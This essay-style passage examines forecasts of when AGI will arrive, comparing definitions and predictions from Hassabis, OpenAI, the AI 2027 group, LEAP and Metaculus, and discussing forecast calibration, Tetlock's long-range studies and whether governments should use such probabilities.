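Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes his test for it, in which an AI given only the scientific knowledge people had before 1901 would have to work out relativity and Einstein's other 1905 results by itself. Hardly any human could do that. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala) gives his definition as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which sounds much easier to meet. A forecast of two to three years is far bolder if AGI has to pass the Einstein test than if it only needs human-level cognition.

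OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model qualifies as AGI, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). His own words, as quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), were vaguer and impossible to test. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". A few days earlier, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026), though that same summer he had given December as the date for its arrival.

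In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Australian specialists, including the AI researcher Toby Walsh, disputed Brockman's claim. The claim is defensible under a lenient definition of AGI, since a single system can now outdo most educated adults at essays, programming and mathematics. It is much harder to defend if AGI has to do original research, because the models METR examined in November could not design even one useful test of AI.

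The *AI 2027* group has changed its dates several times this year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November, Lifland and colleagues went further, and all of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This means AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

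Anthropic has predicted that by early 2027 there will be "powerful AI", roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers this unlikely, but gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all.

The highest published probability, a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, is one of the least informative. Metaculus forecasters gave that estimate in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the question only requires a machine to do well in graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. They agree with the 96% but think it reveals little about AGI.

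| Forecaster | Date | What has to arrive | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brockman, September 2026 | Now | Not defined | "Not unreasonable to feel" |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Early 2027 | Smarter than Nobel winners in most fields | No number |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher | "Likely" |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Before 2028 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% |
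| Hassabis, October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 | All the cognitive abilities of the human mind | No number |
| Erdil, November 2026 | By late 2029 | A runaway loop of AI improving AI research | 10–20% |
| Metaculus, 2024 | Before 2040 | Success in graduate exams | 96% |
| *Transformative AGI by 2043*, 2023 | By 2043 | Nearly all human work at human cost or less | Under 1% |
| LEAP, June 2026 | 2050 | Better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, at up to five times the cost | 50% |
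| Larson and Deutsch | None | A machine with general intelligence | Decline to give one |

Definitions explain only part of this spread. Lifland and colleagues describe their white-collar AI as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is harder to achieve than LEAP's AGI in every respect except cost. Yet they give it about an even chance of arriving before 2028, while LEAP's median is more than twenty years later. Few panellists would move their forecasts by twenty years because of METR's study of Anthropic alone, which came out five months after LEAP published its figure.

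### What seventy years of failure show

Every prediction of AGI that has come due has failed, unless Brockman is right, but the same is true of any one-time event until it happens. Until November, every predicted date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had passed without one. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in December 1903.

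Predictions that AGI would arrive in 1980, 2000 or 2020 were certain to fail whether it arrives in 2030 or 2100, so their failure alone is not evidence for 2100 over 2030.

Failed forecasts can count against a way of forecasting. If an institute had announced every year from 1956 to 1996 that AGI had a 50% chance of arriving within twenty years, all 41 of its forecasts would have failed by 2016. If the 50% figure had been right each time and the forecasts were independent, like 41 coin tosses, the chance of them all failing would be about one in two trillion, so nobody should trust the institute's forecasts again.

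But the forecasts overlap. If someone had built AGI in 1985, about twenty of them would have come true together. For all 41 to fail, AGI only has to stay away for sixty years, or three periods of twenty. If the institute was perfectly calibrated, AGI had a 50% chance of missing each period after missing the ones before, so the chance that all 41 forecasts fail is

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

A well-calibrated institute would have a record this bad one time in eight.

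A rival forecast that gave AGI an even chance of taking more than 200 years would have put the chance of sixty years without AGI at 2^(−60/200), or about 81%. The record therefore favours the rival by about 6.5 to 1. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally likely to be right should now be about 87% confident in the rival. That is a substantial change, but far smaller than odds of two trillion to one would justify. The 95 dates that Armstrong and Sotala analysed overlap in the same way, so they too count as only a handful of independent forecasts.

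Failed predictions count much more heavily against forecasters who were sure. If Simon was 95% confident that machines would do any human work by 1980, he gave what actually happened a 5% chance. Two such failures in a row would have a one in 400 chance. Past failures are therefore a strong reason to distrust an unqualified prediction of AGI in 2027, but only a moderate reason to distrust a forecast that gives it a 30% chance.

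### Which record applies now

Anyone who judges current timelines by past predictions has to choose whose predictions to use, because different groups have erred in different directions. The dates predicted for AGI since 1950 have been too early, while recent predictions of when AI would do particular tasks on a computer have mostly been too late. Company leaders have tended to predict too early, some by a lot. Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, which AI Forecast Ledger marks as a miss.

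The people who made the early predictions had little evidence. When Minsky made his forecast in 1967, nobody had a measure of how fast programs were improving. A forecaster today has seven years of METR's measurements and can test a system that does most of what the founders promised. The early errors are therefore a weak reason to discount today's forecasts heavily.

In the 1980s, however, the builders of expert systems also had impressive new programs and thought the old failures no longer counted. The comparison is weaker than sceptics sometimes suggest, because each of those programs worked in one narrow field, whereas the same model can now repair software, write essays and prove theorems. It is still useful, because AI's founders misjudged how hard the remaining work would be, and nobody today knows how hard it will be to automate original research or learning on the job. A forecaster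 who assumes that these will go as quickly as programming did is making the same sort of guess.

The old record therefore seems most relevant to abilities AI still lacks, and the recent record to abilities it has and is improving.

### Forecasts twenty-five years ahead

There is very little evidence on whether people who forecast well a year ahead also forecast well much further ahead, and the best of it comes from forecasts of world politics. It is therefore unclear whether someone who has predicted next year's AI well is a good guide to 2040.

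In 1988 and 1997 Philip Tetlock asked small groups how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also gave probabilities for changes to national borders. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadlines had passed in 2022.

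They used the Brier score, which for a single forecast is

(f − x)²

where f is the probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives 90% to something that happens scores 0.01, and one who gives 90% to something that does not happen scores 0.81. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' scores averaged 0.034 and the others' 0.057. When specialists put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. Over 10 and 25 years, the specialists also did far better than a rule that predicts no change. On borders, the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage, and errors grew over time about two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons.

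This suggests that forecasting skill over five years can extend to 25 years in some subjects, but the evidence is thin. The 1988 group had 13 members, four of them specialists, and the 1997 group had 34. They took about a minute per country, and 65% of their answers were zero. Only three countries on the list became nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues attribute any predictability they found to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". They deliberately chose subjects that change more slowly than AI.

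Muehlhauser, who also studied the history of AI forecasts, reports in Open Philanthropy's 2019 *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that he could learn very little from old forecasts of ten years or more. Some were clear enough to score, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, when the true figure was about 370. But a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 was too vague to score. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and often nobody planned to check the results. There was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with, so a high score might just mean that the questions were easy.

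Muehlhauser also looked into the common claim, drawn from Tetlock's earlier work, that experts do no better than chance when forecasting more than five years ahead. Accuracy did fall towards chance, but by less than he had assumed. Long-range forecasting has therefore not been shown to fail, because it has hardly been tested fairly.

An AGI forecast for 2040 requires a view on whether known methods will be enough, and a good record of predicting benchmark scores a year ahead provides little evidence about that.

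### Why one event cannot show calibration

Under any one definition of AGI, forecasts can be checked against only one result, but it can take many results to show which of two forecasters is better. Suppose one forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 60% chance and another gives each a 40% chance. If the true chance is 60%, it takes about 37 events on average for the results to favour the first forecaster by 20 to 1. Asking for dates under thirty definitions of AGI would not solve this, because one breakthrough could satisfy most of them in the same year.

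Tetlock's data include an example of how much forecasters' scores can depend on one event. In 1997 he also asked about the use of nuclear weapons in combat. The specialists gave an average of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, and the others gave 13% and 18%. None were used, so the specialists scored better, 0.01 against 0.06. Had one been used before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73, even though the specialists' views would have been no more or less reasonable.

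The accuracy of very small probabilities is even harder to check. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows the true chance of every event and another who also knows it but never gives a probability below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better.

It is still possible to check whether someone's forecasts are consistent with each other. If an event has the same chance f of happening in every year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

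1 − (1 − f)^T.

A constant 10% yearly chance of AGI implies a 41% chance within five years and 65% within ten. Someone who gives 10% for next year and 20% for the next ten must think that AGI will become much less likely if it doesn't come soon. There could be a reason, such as a shortage of money or electricity, but the forecaster should be able to name it. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people raised their probabilities too little as the period grew, and that the nuclear specialists came closest to the constant-chance formula. Consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong, and the yearly chance of AGI may well be rising.

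### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should ignore estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases, by deriving the number from a sound theory, or by having a good record. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur. Extinction caused by AI has no similar past cases and no theory from which to derive a probability, and it is too rare and too distant for anyone to build up a record of forecasting it. titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that data on deaths caused by AI so far would describe today's technology, not the future technology that people fear.

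The published numbers vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor call such figures "feelings dressed up as numbers". They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject.

They do not apply all of this to dates for AGI. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, and say that someone who has predicted several milestones well will probably do well on later ones. AGI counts as a milestone if its definition is as specific as LEAP's. A forecast for 2028 can then draw on trends and recent records. A forecast for 2050 has much less evidence to support it and is closer to the forecasts they reject. They also advised giving more weight to trained forecasters than to AI experts,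 but the experts have since predicted AI progress better.

The usual reply is that governments have to act on some estimate, even an unstated one. A government that makes no preparations for AGI is acting as if AGI were unlikely or far off. One commenter on the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk if the risk is so uncertain. The question is fair because their claim is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

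A decision may need only a rough probability. Suppose a government retraining programme costs $1 billion and will save $10 billion if AGI arrives by 2035, and nothing otherwise. The programme is worth the money if the chance of AGI by then is above 10%, so someone who says 15% and someone who says 60% should both support it. If it would save only $2 billion, the chance has to be above 50%, and the government needs to know which estimate is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. That is good advice when such policies exist, but it does not settle whether to halt the development of stronger models, where either choice could be a very serious mistake.

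Numerical forecasts also show when forecasters change their minds. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their estimate rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% on 11 February, thirteen days before the invasion. A newspaper that called an invasion "possible" throughout would have been correct, but its readers would not have learned that forecasters thought it was becoming more likely.

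### One probability, a range or none

A single probability does not distinguish chance from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) explains the difference with a die. Someone has seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side in six has a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief in a star is about 17%. Up to four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is about 67%. Asked for a single probability, the person might say 33%, because a third of the visible sides have a star. If the person saw all six sides, the Belief and the Plausibility would be equal.

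Lohn suggests asking experts to divide 100% between evidence for an event, evidence against it and ignorance. Two people who both give AGI by 2035 a 60% chance might answer very differently. One might say 60% for, 40% against and no ignorance. The other might say 6% for, 4% against and 90% ignorance, which is the same balance based on much less evidence. The second person should change their mind much more easily, and somebody planning a career or a budget would want to know that. However, the 90% is also a guess, and the resulting range of 6% to 96% gives a decision-maker little help in choosing what to do.

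Forecasters can often say where their uncertainty comes from. In the earlier invented example, the chance of AGI by 2035 is 70% if known methods are enough and 15% if they are not. The overall chance is therefore 26% if known methods have a 20% chance of being enough, and 59% if they have an 80% chance. When a forecaster explains a range of 26–59% this way, readers can see what the forecaster is unsure about and what kind of evidence would narrow the range. Giving a range of 5–95% with no explanation is close to declining to forecast.

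Ranges from a model are usually too narrow because they leave out the chance that the model is wrong. In August, the most aggressive version of the *AI 2027* group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Lifland and colleagues then derived a speed-up of 1.7 times from METR's study. Suppose someone had been 80% sure that the model was sound, and thought that such a speed-up had a 30% chance if it was not. After the study, they should be only about 35% sure that the model is sound. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but could not reach a firm conclusion.

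Much of the judgment in such models goes into choosing their inputs. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* acknowledges that nobody knows how long a task an automated coder would have to manage, or whether any finite length would be enough. In April Kokotajlo cut this requirement from three years of human work to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He estimated at the time that task length was doubling every four months, so that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. The change may have been sensible, but a reader who saw only the new date would not know that it depended on his impression of a single model.

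Refusing to give a number, as Deutsch does, avoids false precision but makes a view impossible to score. People who refuse generally use words such as "unlikely" instead, which readers interpret very differently. Studies of forecasts in world politics have found that rounding probabilities into a few verbal categories makes them less accurate. Those forecasts looked only months ahead, so the studies don't show that the difference between 40% and 45% means anything for AGI in 2040. It seems better to give a rough number with a range, and say which assumption makes the range so wide, than to give a bare percentage or no number at all.

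If the difficulty is in defining AGI, a forecaster can name judges to decide whether it has arrived. Metaculus did this when it asked whether a supposed new kind of nuclear reaction would prove effective before 2019. It named two people to decide whether the evidence was convincing, and three physicists to vote if the two disagreed. An AGI forecaster who did the same would also be predicting what the judges will think.

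### Incentives and borrowed opinions

Forecasters may have reasons to give a date besides believing it. Hassabis also runs Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that raised $2.1 billion in May, and 澎湃新闻 presents its progress as one of the grounds for the shorter timeline. A system that predicts how drugs bind to proteins is weak evidence about general intelligence, but enthusiasm about AI helps both the company and the forecast. Reaching AGI used to have consequences under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Brockman said in September that it no longer does, and Siegler concludes that OpenAI now loses nothing by using the term for marketing.

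These incentives do not always distort forecasts as expected. Tetlock and colleagues thought that nuclear specialists might exaggerate the spread of nuclear weapons because this would make their knowledge seem more important. The specialists did overestimate it, but by less than non-specialists did. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect a different bias among people who work on AI safety, who can show commitment by giving a high estimate of the danger. Sceptics also have reputations to protect, and someone known for criticising hype would find it embarrassing to announce that AGI is two years away.

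Forecasters also copy each other, and a copied opinion may add little evidence, as Goldman showed for experts in general. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that later forecasters can start from published medians and barely change them. Few people publish detailed dates. Redwood Research's post on Anthropic thanks Cotra, Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments, and all three publish their own forecasts. They still disagree, so they are not simply repeating each other.

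This autumn's shifts to earlier dates have an even narrower common source, METR's study of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues say it influenced them more than anything else, and it was also one of Patel's reasons for expecting superintelligence by 2030. METR guessed that "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration it found was due to AI. If the true speed-up is 1.3 times, the bottom of METR's range, AI accounts for a speed-up of only about 1.2 times, and several people would have to move their forecasts later at the same time.

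Lifland and colleagues used several methods to check their new date. Simple extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The old model, restricted to the runs that matched METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods start from the same few months of data about one company. But Lifland and colleagues published each result next to their overall judgment, so readers can see how much of the forecast comes from the data and how much from the forecasters.
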